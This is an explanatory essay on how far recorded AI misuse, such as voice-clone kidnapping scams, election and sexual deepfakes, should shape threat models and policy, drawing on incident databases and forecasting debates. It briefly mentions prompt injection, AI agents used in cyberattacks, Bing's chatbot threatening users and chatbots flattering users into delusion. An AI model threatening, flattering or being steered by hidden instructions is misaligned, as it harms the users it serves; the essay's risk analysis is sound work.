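# How much should early misuse of AI shape threat models?

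## Background: how technologies spread and how AI misuse is recorded

A threat model sets out who might cause which harm, how they might do it, how likely it is and how severe it would be. Banks, police forces, regulators and technology companies use threat models to choose their defences. People who write them for artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about where to begin. Some begin with recorded misuse, much of which is fraud, political deception and faked sexual images. Others begin with what AI may make possible once it is widespread and combined with other inventions.

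The choice of starting point affects how money gets spent. Suppose an agency must divide a fixed budget between two threats. One is AI-assisted fraud, which appears often in the records. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), the yearly summary from its Internet Crime Complaint Center, counted 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI and put the losses at more than $893 million. Investment scams accounted for about $632 million of that. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorted the 148 entries added to the AI Incident Database, a public archive, between May and July 2026. Scams and impersonation were the largest group, with 27 entries, although Atherton warned against reading the groups as a measure of how often each harm occurs.

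The other threat is an AI-driven cyberattack that stops a country's banks and payment systems for a long period. The Dutch central bank warned of such disruption in November 2026. The warning is listed in the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, compiles from news reports. The entry includes a note that no actual incident had yet come to light. On the same day, the OECD listed attacks in which autonomous AI agents had compromised Italian organisations and critical infrastructure, so the record does include AI-driven cyberattacks, but not one that caused a long payment outage.

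If the agency spent in proportion to recorded losses, all of the money would go to fraud, because the outage has so far cost nothing. But that empty record is weak guidance, because it would look the same whether the attack was impossible or three years away. To judge which is more likely, the agency needs some view of how a new technology's uses change as it spreads.

### From capability to adaptation

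Economists call a technology general-purpose when it keeps improving long after its invention, spreads to many sectors, and gains much of its value from further inventions built around it. Electricity and the computer are standard examples. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, places AI in the same class and distinguishes four things that people often lump together as "AI progress". In the essay, invention means developing new methods, such as large language models, and innovation means making products from them. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the spread of its use through a society.

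A follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, turns these distinctions into a path with four stages. First, researchers build a model with a new capability. A company then has to turn the model into a product, and this step can matter more than it seems to. OpenAI's "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, had been available for nearly a year while hardly anyone used them. Use rose sharply only when OpenAI changed the product so that GPT-5, released in August 2025, chose the right model automatically.

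Next, individual users have to learn what the product is good for and change their habits. At this stage, many people can be using it, but only a little. The essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute cites a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that their use came to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown a great deal since then, but the figures still show why the number of people who have tried a technology is a poor measure of how far it has spread into regular use. From here on, "diffusion" means this spread into regular use.

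In the last stage, organisations and institutions adapt with new workflows, job descriptions and rules on who is liable when something goes wrong. These changes often need many people to act together, so they tend to be the slowest and hardest to predict. The usual example is factory electrification, where the large gains came only after owners had redesigned whole factories, decades after the first power stations opened.

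Much of the work in the later stages is complementary innovation, meaning the further inventions, skills, institutions or reorganisation that a technology needs before a given use becomes worthwhile. For example, a home freezer is of limited use to a family until nearby shops sell frozen food, and the shops cannot sell it until they have freezer cabinets and a supplier has refrigerated lorries. These additions change what a household can do with its freezer without improving the freezer itself.

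Harmful uses depend on complements too. Voice-cloning software earns a scammer nothing without a phone number to call, a frightening story to keep the victim on the line, and a way to move the money out of reach. Fraudsters had all of these before voice cloning arrived, which is one plausible reason fraud was among the first misuses to appear in large numbers. Other harmful uses may still lack a complement. Early misuse here means the harmful uses recorded while a technology is new and the complements for other harmful uses are missing, and mature misuse means those that prevail once the technology is widespread and those complements exist. The dispute over threat models is largely about how much we can learn about mature misuse from early misuse.

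### Incidents, near misses, exposure and anchoring

An incident is a recorded event in which an AI system contributed to harm. AI is now in the background of a great many events, so "contributed" needs a test. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors to exclude an event if the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. The system need not be the only or main cause, and deliberate misuse counts as well as malfunction.

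A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Atherton and McGregor, who call this a "near harm", add the condition that something outside the system must have prevented the harm. For example, it is a near harm if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down, because that safeguard is part of the system.

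A single event can include both a harm and a near miss. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1482* (2026), a man in Washington state reportedly wired $13,000 to callers who had used a copy of his daughter's voice to convince him that she had been kidnapped. They kept him on the phone for about 30 hours and wanted another $17,000, but a bank manager and the police then established that the daughter was safe. The $13,000 loss counts as a harm, and the attempt to get $17,000 more counts as a near miss.

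Databases of AI incidents define "incident" somewhat differently. The AI Incident Database includes near harms. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* counts only events that caused actual harm as incidents, and calls anything that could plausibly lead to harm a "hazard". Hazards are a much wider category than near misses, because nothing needs to have gone wrong. The Dutch central bank's warning and the start of driverless taxi tests in California are both hazards under the OECD's definition.

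Exposure is the amount of use, or the number of people or systems at risk. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, define it as "the opportunity for harm to occur". Dividing harm by exposure gives the harm rate. If successful voice-clone frauds double in a year while fraudulent calls triple, each call is only two-thirds as likely to succeed as before. An agency that counted only the successful frauds might conclude that the technique was becoming more effective, when criminals were just using it more.

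Anchoring means letting recorded misuse set the starting estimate of future risk, so that other evidence moves the estimate only partly. Suppose the agency begins with a 95-to-5 split in favour of fraud because that roughly matches its case files. Its engineers then present evidence about payment systems that, taken alone, would justify an even split. If the agency moves only to 85 to 15, it has anchored on the case files. The word is neutral here, although psychologists usually treat anchoring as a bias. If past misuse is a good guide to future misuse, the agency should move only partly in response to new evidence, but it is hard to know how far.

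### Four kinds of record

Most of what outsiders know about AI misuse comes from four kinds of record, each with its own reporting bias.

The best-known records are databases built from news. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, launched the AI Incident Database in November 2020. According to the database's *Representation and Imagination for Preventing AI Harms*, the coalition modeled it on aviation databases and hoped to stop developers from repeating one another's failures. Contributors submit articles, and human editors decide what qualifies. When Mengesha and colleagues examined the archive in 2026, it had received 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named people.

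The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1505* (2026) is a typical entry. A paragraph describes how a mother in Martinez, California, reportedly wired $5,400 to Mexico during a five-hour call in which scammers played what she took to be her daughter's panicked voice. The entry also lists the date, the alleged developers and users of the technology, the people harmed and a risk category (fraud, scams and targeted manipulation), and links to the one news story it is based on.

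The OECD compiles its monitor largely by machine. The news service Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. According to the OECD, language models then sort the groups that concern AI into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, and write a title, summary and labels for each incident or hazard. By late November 2026 the monitor held about 19,349 incidents and hazards, including the Martinez call. The OECD's entry for the call, *AI Voice Cloning Used in Fake Kidnapping Scam Leads to Financial Loss* (2026), has a three-line summary, labels for economic and psychological harm, and a short machine-written argument for treating the event as an incident.

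AI companies compile the second kind of record. They look for abuse on their own services, ban the accounts responsible and publish some of what they find. Mengesha and colleagues draw on such reports from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including Anthropic's November 2025 account of what it called the first reported AI-orchestrated espionage campaign. An entry usually covers one operation and describes who seems to have been behind it, what they used the model for and how the company responded. It can include details of the users' requests that no journalist or victim could supply.

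For the third kind, academic researchers study the forums where criminals exchange advice and tools. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) uses CrimeBB, a collection of posts that the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre has gathered from underground and dark-web forums, and finds relevant discussions by searching for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (writing software by describing it to an AI). Each entry is a forum post in which someone asks for help, complains about a tool or offers one for sale, so there may be no victim yet. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud discussions on the dark-web forum Dread, assigns posts to stages of the crime, from acquiring a capability to extracting the money. Most of the talk about AI falls in the capability stage.

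Legally required reports are the newest kind of record and the hardest for outsiders to use. Mengesha and colleagues summarised the laws as of May 2026. The European Union's AI Act requires providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers of general-purpose models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk must report theirs to the EU's AI Office. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers only a handful of leading developers and grave events, namely catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a system. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 2027, is similarly narrow. Companies send these reports to official bodies, and none of the laws requires those bodies to publish them.

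General crime statistics, such as the FBI's complaint counts, supplement these sources, but their AI categories are recent. The FBI's tables for complainants aged 60 and over include an AI figure for 2025 but none for 2023 or 2024.

### The question

The agency has to use all this to rank risks for the date when each defence will start to work. Training bank staff to interrupt suspicious transfers, as the manager in Washington state did, might take a year. A back-up payment channel that keeps shops open during an attack could take five years to design, buy and test. Replacing banks' old systems could take fifteen. The time between deciding on a defence and having it work is its lead time, and if that is long, the misuse that prompted the decision may have been replaced by another kind before the defence is ready.

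A record of today's fraud might therefore deserve a lot of weight in one of these decisions and very little in another. The agency can also rank risks without that record, using capability tests, engineers' knowledge of where payment systems are weak, and the history of earlier technologies. The question is how much the records of AI misuse should change the ranking that this other evidence alone would support, for decisions that take effect in one, five or fifteen years.

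## The case for starting from recorded misuse

The simplest argument for starting from recorded misuse is that harms repeat when people forget them. The founders of the AI Incident Database took this as their premise. Ideally, each AI failure would happen only once, but the industry had no formal history of its failures, and the founders saw harms beginning to recur. Their archive includes a passport-photo checker that told Asian applicants their eyes were closed, and a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian.

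Deliberate misuse repeats for a different reason. The maker of the passport checker did not want the fault to happen again, but a fraudster whose script has worked wants to reuse it, and other fraudsters can learn it. We should therefore expect misuse to persist more than accidents do, at least until somebody blocks the method or criminals find a better one. This is a strong reason to trust the record when forecasting one year ahead. If an agency saw hundreds of cloned-voice kidnapping calls last year, it should expect more of them next year. The record is a less reliable guide over five or fifteen years, and the case for using it then depends partly on whether reasoning about harms that have not happened yet does any better.

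### How the forecasts of 2018 turned out

Critics of basing threat models on forecasts say forecasts have a poor track record. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who published an essay in 2021 on what AI would look like in 2026. His predictions about the technology proved "eerily accurate", but those about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he later conceded. A threat model needs both kinds of prediction, because it has to cover what people will do with a capability once they have it.

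A forecast specifically about misuse makes a better test. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) described attacks using technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. Its 26 authors, who came from universities, AI companies and civil-society groups, said that their scenarios were not "definitive forecasts" and that some might never happen. It is therefore fairer to judge them on whether they identified the threats that came to matter than to count every scenario that didn't occur as an error. The table compares five of their predictions with events up to 2026. Much of the evidence on outcomes comes from *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026).

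| Prediction in 2018 | What had happened by 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals imitate people's voices and perhaps, eventually, their faces in video chats | Cloned-voice fraud is well documented. Rescorla cites a Swiss businessman who transferred several million francs after hearing what seemed to be his business partner | Correct |
| AI speeds up the discovery and exploitation of software flaws | Anthropic's Mythos model found 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, and attackers have used AI agents in real operations | Correct, though the strongest evidence came after the five-year window |
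| Attackers exploit weaknesses in AI systems, for example by corrupting their training data | Such attacks occur, but a prominent type is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the AI will read | Right target, different method |
| Fake videos of leaders and personalised messages influence voters | Deepfakes (realistic AI-made imitations of real people) appeared in the 2024 elections, but in small numbers and with little visible effect | Right method, effect not shown |
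| A criminal gang uses AI-found flaws to spread ransomware to hundreds of millions of devices | No known outbreak has come close to this scale | Has not happened |

Brundage and colleagues predicted the kinds of misuse well, but their scale and effects less well. Five predictions cannot give a success rate for the whole list, which also included drone swarms, a bomb carried by a cleaning robot and software that flags dissidents to the police. But the table is evidence that speculation about misuse has some value.

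In February 2018, Brundage and colleagues reported that there was no publicly documented case of an AI-based cyberattack, and that the only known examples were experiments by security researchers. A threat model built only from AI misuse recorded at the time would therefore have left out AI-assisted hacking, which their speculative report included. The main objection to the argument from failed forecasts is that such failures show prediction is hard, not that the record predicts better.

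Defenders of starting from recorded misuse can answer that the record should include the whole history of crime, since impersonation fraud and hacking, for example, were common long before AI. The Integrity Institute's *Don’t Let Generative AI Distract Us from the Real Election Risks*, written by someone who has worked on election security at large technology companies, similarly argues that new AI tools "primarily facilitate old harms". This is a good answer, but it changes the position, because databases of AI incidents are then no longer the main source and somebody still has to judge which old crimes AI will make easier. Brundage and colleagues made that kind of judgement when they predicted that AI would expand existing threats.

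The *Guide* says that the popularity of AI companions surprised most observers, as did the harm caused by chatbots that flatter their users and agree with them too readily. One such harm is "AI psychosis", a loose term for delusions that develop or worsen during long conversations with a chatbot. Brundage and colleagues are not to blame for missing this, because they covered only deliberate attacks. A record of earlier incidents would not have predicted it either. But a good record can reveal a new harm soon after the first cases, so it is worth keeping even if it is a poor guide to the distant future.

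### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

The best-known failed forecast was about elections. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe short-term global risk and warned that AI was amplifying both. Dozens of countries voted that year, and several groups counted election deepfakes.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in a database compiled by *WIRED*. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. Some candidates used AI to translate their speeches, and one who had lost his voice to laryngitis used a clone of it to speak to voters. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making the same content without AI, by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, for example, would have cost no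 more than a few hundred dollars.

Other counts were also low. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* cites a study by the International Panel on the Information Environment that found 215 cases of deepfake electoral disinformation across 50 countries. CIVICUS also reports Meta's finding that such material made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms. In the United States, the News Literacy Project found seven times as many "cheap fakes", made with ordinary editing or staging, as AI-generated items. Carr and Köhler (2024), in *AI-pocalypse Now?*, concluded that AI disinformation campaigns had been rarer and less effective than most people expected.

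These figures have limits. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that a low count could mean the database missed many cases. It is also hard to tell from a count of fakes how many people believed them or what other effects the fakes had. One researcher said in PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* that deepfakes seemed quite effective at stirring up hostility between parties and at making false impressions of candidates stick, neither of which requires changing anyone's vote. All the counts are for 2024, so they cannot show whether the elections of 2025 and 2026, with better and cheaper tools, went the same way.

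Even so, the alarmists were clearly wrong about 2024, as others had been before. OpenAI held back its strongest GPT-2 models in 2019 partly because of similar fears, and people raised them again before the American election of 2020 and when Meta released its LLaMA language model in 2023. The forecasters had assumed that propagandists were short of content. Kapoor and Narayanan had argued before 2024 that the real difficulty was getting people to see and believe that content, which AI did little to solve, and they predicted no flood of effective misinformation.

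One group of forecasters got the elections right by reasoning about what was holding propagandists back. A count of past deepfakes would have given no reason to expect the low numbers to last. Threat modelers should perhaps identify the obstacle that AI is supposed to remove and check that it really is an obstacle.

### What attackers find worthwhile

That lesson also supports another argument for starting from the record, which is that laboratory demonstrations do not show what criminals find worthwhile. Brundage and colleagues described an experiment in which a system built by the security company ZeroFox read people's Twitter posts and wrote each of them a tailored message with a link. Many people clicked, which showed that a machine could do the job, but a criminal also has to consider whether the new method earns more money than the old one and how likely it is to lead to prison.

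A laboratory test can measure how cheap a fake is to make, but records of misuse also show the penalties that may deter people from making one. In January 2024, a fake Joe Biden robocall told voters in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. The man who made the recording said it took 20 minutes and cost $1. According to PolitiFact, the political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and nobody repeated the stunt. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found similar caution among influencers and political consultants, who tend to make their use of AI obvious to limit legal and reputational risks.

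A demonstration can also test the wrong step. Rescorla mentions an old experiment in which two physicists designed a plausible nuclear weapon using only published literature. Terrorists still could not easily build a bomb, because the nuclear material is much harder to get than the design. For the same reason, an AI model that could produce such a design would change little. Rescorla is more worried about chemical and biological weapons. Terrorists have made and used the nerve agent sarin, many of the starting materials are easy to buy, and AI advice might help with laboratory technique, which is difficult.

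Records of what attackers do, such as posts on cybercrime forums and Anthropic's data on misused accounts, avoid these problems because they show the choices people make when they face real risks and have to put in real effort. But those risks and that effort differ between attackers and can change over time. The threat of prosecution may deter an American political consultant but do little to deter an anonymous gang abroad, and a method that is too much trouble this year may be worth using once somebody sells it as a service. Some hacking techniques that existed only as experiments in 2018 are now in use. A demonstration is therefore weak evidence about next year's crime and somewhat better evidence about what to watch for later.

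### Sexual deepfakes since 2017

If attackers copy whatever works, the first successful misuses should last. Sexual deepfakes are a good test because they were among the first misuses of generative AI to attract wide attention. In late 2017, Reddit users began sharing pornographic videos in which software had replaced the performers' faces with other people's. Reddit and several pornography sites soon cracked down on them.

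Brundage and colleagues, who were writing their report at the time, thought the crackdown had probably slowed the spread of the technique. They treated the videos mainly as an early sign that people would lose trust in video evidence. Their scenarios include fake videos of political leaders but no sexual images, so they knew about the existing misuse but focused on a political threat that has so far done less harm than they feared.

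The sexual images persisted. MrDeepfakes, a site devoted to them, closed in 2025 after press coverage of its users and the passage of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, an American law against publishing intimate images without consent. But Rescorla cites research by Cuevas and Ribeiro which suggests that the users moved to other sites and that overall activity did not fall. In early 2026, Grok, an AI system built into the social network X, caused controversy when users asked it to turn ordinary photographs that people had posted into explicit images, which then appeared on X. Rescorla says this happened on a large scale but gives no count.

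A threat model based on recorded misuse in early 2018 would have put sexual images of real people near the top, and that would still have been right eight years later. It would also have pointed to a useful defence, since the first crackdown took place on mainstream platforms and Rescorla's advice in 2026 is to concentrate there. It would probably have missed how easy the abuse would become. In 2017 a user had to find and run face-swapping software, but by 2026 a typed request on a major social network was enough.

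This is the best single case for starting from the record, but copying may not fully explain why the misuse lasted. Sexual deepfakes need few complements beyond a photograph and somewhere to post the result. The abuser does not have to deceive the victim, collect a payment or get past a bank, and the spread of AI gives people no reason to stop. If that is why the misuse lasted, we should expect other misuses to persist when their complements already exist, but the case is much weaker evidence about misuses that still lack one.

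The Biden robocall also shows that publicity is not enough to make a misuse spread. The call was early, cheap and widely reported, but its organiser got only a fine and criminal charges from it. An agency deciding which of today's misuses will last should therefore look at what the people responsible gained from them, which a count of incidents does not show.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

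The remaining argument concerns government restrictions meant to prevent harm. These are certain to burden the people they bind, so many people think they need better support than a guess about the future. Dickinson makes this case at length in the law article *Law Proofing the Future*. He argues that legislators cannot know enough about a fast-moving technology to write good rules for it, that early rules can lock in early designs, and that large companies end up shaping the rules to suit themselves. He thinks existing law on fraud and injury can deal with most new harms as they arise. He gives the example of a Mississippi law requiring social networks to check users' ages, which led the small network Bluesky to stop operating in the state.

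A milder version of this view became prominent in 2024, during the fight over SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Seventeen researchers, led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, published a statement in the same spirit, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024). They wanted more research on risks, more openness from developers and better monitoring of harms after release. In the version published by Stanford RegLab, they warned that major legislation could do more harm than good if legislators did not clearly understand the risks. They also wrote that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence.

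Critics suspected that this standard would decide the question in advance. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, noted that many people who called for evidence-based policy were sceptical of catastrophic risks, and that their implied advice was to leave those risks alone until more was known. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gave the most detailed reply.

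They argue, first, that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others, and a harm without precedent leaves no evidence until it happens. A government that acts only on existing evidence will therefore neglect certain risks even if it reads that evidence fairly.

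Casper and colleagues' second argument is that ignorance is a reason for some kinds of regulation. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. But process rules can produce the missing knowledge, so they see poor understanding as a reason to adopt those rules sooner. They list 15 such measures, including registering advanced models with the government, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of these as of February 2025, and the United States had adopted one.

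This distinction answers much of the 2024 statement but only part of Dickinson's case. Casper and colleagues describe the cost of a registration rule as some extra paperwork for a few companies, which is plausible for firms that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. But the Mississippi law also governs how companies operate, and complying with it was too much for Bluesky. Process rules are cheap only if legislators limit them to companies that can afford to comply.

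Casper and colleagues also alleged that the statement hid conflicts of interest. Five of its seventeen authors had ties to for-profit companies that it did not disclose, including a vice-president at Meta and co-founders of several AI firms. A note added in October 2024 mentioned some authors' unlisted affiliations without specifying them. Casper and colleagues compare this with the way tobacco companies once called for more research to delay regulation. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* is sympathetic to the comparison but notes that it has limits, because some leaders of AI companies publicly stress the dangers of their own products. The undisclosed ties are a good reason to check the statement's argument carefully, but they do not show that it is wrong.

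By the following summer the two sides had moved closer together. All seventeen authors, with three others, published *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* in *Science* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025). They wrote that policy should help to generate evidence as well as follow it, and that governments can treat disagreement among experts as a reason to speed up research. This is close to what Casper and colleagues had asked for. The main question still dividing the two sides is how long a government should wait before it imposes a burdensome restriction to prevent a harm that nobody has yet recorded.

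How much evidence a threat model needs depends heavily on what the proposed defence would do to other people. Suppose the agency wants to stop companies from releasing AI models that are good at hacking, because someone might use one to shut down the payment system. That would take a useful tool away from many people, including those who repair software, so it is reasonable to ask for strong evidence first. A back-up payment channel would cost public money, but it wouldn't restrict anyone, and it would also help if the system failed for some other reason. The agency can therefore justify the channel with much weaker evidence, even though both proposals respond to the same kind of attack, which has not yet been recorded.

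## The case against anchoring, and two alternatives

A back-up payment channel may need only weak evidence, but it needs some, and the record of AI misuse does not supply it. The main argument for building the channel anyway is about how technologies develop:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology.
2. The main uses of such technologies change as complementary innovations arrive.
3. Misuse changes in the same way.
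4. Some defences take longer to build than misuse takes to change.
5. So present misuse should not set long-range priorities.

The conclusion is modest, because the agency can still train bank staff to spot this year's scams and use the record in its fifteen-year plans, as long as the record isn't the deciding factor. But each premise needs its own evidence.

The first premise comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, the Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, who also examined the election deepfakes. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the comparison with earlier technologies. The group expects AI systems to begin improving themselves within two to ten years, and then to overcome many of the obstacles that slowed earlier technologies. But if AI does change faster than electricity did, today's misuse will probably go out of date sooner,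 which strengthens the conclusion.

Historical cases can show whether the uses of a technology change as it spreads. For example, Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe have studied how electricity changed warfare. But evidence about armies and factories may not carry over to criminals. Kapoor and Narayanan point out in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that an attacker can skip the slow reorganisation that factories had to go through. The claim about misuse therefore needs separate evidence about the crimes that grew up around earlier technologies and about what slows criminal groups down today.

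The claim about timing compares a defence's lead time with the turnover time of misuse, which is how long the prevailing forms last before others replace them. Lead times are easier to estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review guided by more than 100 experts, notes that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. This gives a lead time but not a turnover time, because criminals can keep running the same scam as models improve. Incident databases might show how quickly scams change, if changes in reporting do not distort the data.

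The argument also assumes that today's frequent small harms do not predict rare large ones. If minor attacks on banks reliably indicated how close a national outage was, the agency could plan for an outage by counting minor attacks, no matter how much the attackers' methods changed.

### Slow change and unpredictable change

General-purpose technologies have mostly spread slowly. Factory electrification, for example, took decades. On its own, slow diffusion supports anchoring. If misuse changed at that pace, the scams of 2026 would still be typical in 2041, and the agency could plan even its fifteen-year project around them. It would also have time to notice a new threat and respond before it became common.

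The argument against anchoring also holds only if the pattern of misuse changes before the defence is ready. If one kind of scam replaces another every three years, the record of past scams is good enough for designing a training course that takes one year to prepare, but it may mislead the designers of a payment channel that takes five.

Some remedies take so long that they would come too late even in a slow crisis. The AI Futures Project cites antibiotic resistance, unaffordable housing and climate change, where a full return to nuclear power could take decades. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* mentions air traffic control, which still depends on mid-20th-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising it have become obvious. If banks are similarly slow, fifteen years may be an optimistic estimate for replacing their old systems.

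Misuse could change slowly and still be hard to predict. Kapoor and Narayanan stress in the *Guide* that calling AI a "normal" technology does not mean it is predictable. Nobody could have worked out the effects of cars and social media from the machinery or the software, because those effects depended on how people used them. They say that AI's social impact in three to five years is "anyone's guess", even considering only the spread of existing capabilities.

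Yet when people who expect faster progress asked them in 2025 what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would look much the same. Together, these remarks suggest they would trust the present as a guide for about two years but not for five. They were talking about AI's effects in general rather than misuse, and offered no data for either figure. Still, the argument against anchoring needs an estimate of this kind, and this one would mean that today's record is not a reliable guide to the payment channel.

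What should replace the record depends partly on how predictable the changes are. If the agency can work out which new kinds of misuse are coming, it can plan for them. Otherwise, it has to prepare for harm without knowing what form the harm will take.

### Modelling threats that have not happened

One alternative to starting from past misuse is to start from what AI can do. The modeller takes a capability, asks who has a motive to use it for harm, and works out what else those people would need. If they still lack something, that may explain why the attack has not happened, and there would be reason to worry if they got it.

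*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) breaks the route to harm into steps. Somebody develops a capability, it becomes available to others, one of them uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Defenders can intervene before any of these steps. In one example, AI helps terrorists knock critical infrastructure offline, which damages the economy and may cost lives. Governments could deter the attackers through international agreements on justice, use AI to strengthen cyber defences, and limit the damage with spare infrastructure and plans for rapid repair.

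The agency would have to specify what an attacker would need to cause a long payment outage. AI systems can already find many software flaws, but an attacker might still need a route from an office computer into the payment system, knowledge of old software that few outsiders have seen, and a way to stop engineers from restoring the data from backups.

Considering attackers' motives further reduces the number of likely threats. A ransomware gang wants its victim to pay quickly and may have little to gain from months of disruption, while a hostile state might want the disruption but fear retaliation. The agency can reason about this without a past example, and it can test some of its conclusions, for instance by timing how long a bank takes to rebuild its systems from backups.

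*Algorithmic Black Swans*, a law article by Kolt (2024), explains why governments tend to neglect threats of this kind. A "black swan", a term Nassim Taleb popularised in his work on financial crises, is an event with extreme consequences that is hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. Kolt argues that people, including lawmakers, routinely overlook rare disasters, and that conventional risk analysis encourages officials to dismiss whatever looks improbable or is hard to measure. Companies have little reason to compensate for this neglect, because most of the harm from a disaster their systems helped cause would fall on others. Some of that harm could also be irreparable. Kolt imagines attackers exploiting a weakness in the AI systems that control aviation, causing a disaster on the scale of 9/11 and setting off a war.

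Waiting for evidence has another drawback, which Kolt illustrates with a dilemma described by David Collingridge. Collingridge wrote that early in a technology's life, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people see the need, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge was writing about how to control a technology, but an agency that needs five years to build a defence has much the same problem.

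Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for AI policymakers. Governments that act early may choose measures that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed in the meantime. AI makes this dilemma worse because the systems change quickly, while researchers need time to collect evidence about their effects.

In 2025, several AI developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues say it is still difficult to judge how far material barriers hold novices back. The developers acted on what the models could do, without knowing whether a lack of materials, equipment or practical skill would have stopped an attacker anyway.

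Kolt proposes five principles for regulators: try to anticipate large-scale harm, use a mixture of measures that are unlikely to fail together, choose measures that will still work as AI use grows, keep testing new ones, and give extra weight to the worst outcomes. For the last principle, Kolt draws on Cass Sunstein's account of the maximin rule, under which regulators choose the policy whose worst outcome is the least bad. Sunstein thinks the rule is usually a poor guide to policy but a useful one when nobody can assign probabilities to the risks.

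Critics can object that letting the worst case settle the matter would justify almost any fear, because anyone with enough imagination can describe a route from a new AI capability to a catastrophe. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that putting numbers on the risks does not help. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. For an AI catastrophe, there is no useful set of similar past events and no precise model, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

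The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, yet Kapoor and Narayanan do not class that risk as speculative. The group also points to early March 2020, when some people played down COVID-19 because very bad outcomes are rare, while others saw how fast it was spreading and expected a pandemic. It concludes that being very unsure about a danger is no reason to act as if it were absent.

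That is right, but it does not help an agency decide which dangers to take seriously. The group mentions the scare over Halley's Comet in 1910, which came to nothing. Those who were right about COVID-19 had case counts and an explanation of why the counts would keep rising, not just a frightening story. The COVID-19 example therefore supports combining early records with a model more strongly than it supports doing without records.

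A better reply to the objection is that a proper threat model makes claims that people can check. Before the 2024 elections, for instance, Kapoor and Narayanan could dispute the assumption behind the fear of election deepfakes. Tests showing that banks could rebuild their systems within a day would undermine the model of a long payment outage. If a modeller can't say what an attacker still lacks, or what finding would show that the threat is unrealistic, the agency has little reason to spend money on that threat.

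This check should remove the weakest scenarios, but it does not rank the rest or help with threats that nobody has thought of, which will include many of Kolt's black swans. Kolt's advice to spread effort across unrelated measures may therefore be more useful than the advice to anticipate threats.

### Building resilience instead of predicting

Kapoor and Narayanan would go further and make the main defence resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they use Marchant and Stevens's four ways to govern a new technology: analysing its risks in advance, taking precautions, making people liable for the harm they cause, and building resilience. They think risk analysis and precaution suit AI badly, because a system's risks are hard to know before people start using it. They prefer policies that will still help, or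 at least do no damage, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong.

Many of Kapoor and Narayanan's proposals would be useful however AI develops. Governments could protect institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press. They could also hire more technical experts, set up early-warning systems, and encourage software developers to use AI to defend their products. Other proposals are riskier. Releasing powerful models openly would give more people defensive tools, but Kapoor and Narayanan accept that it could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

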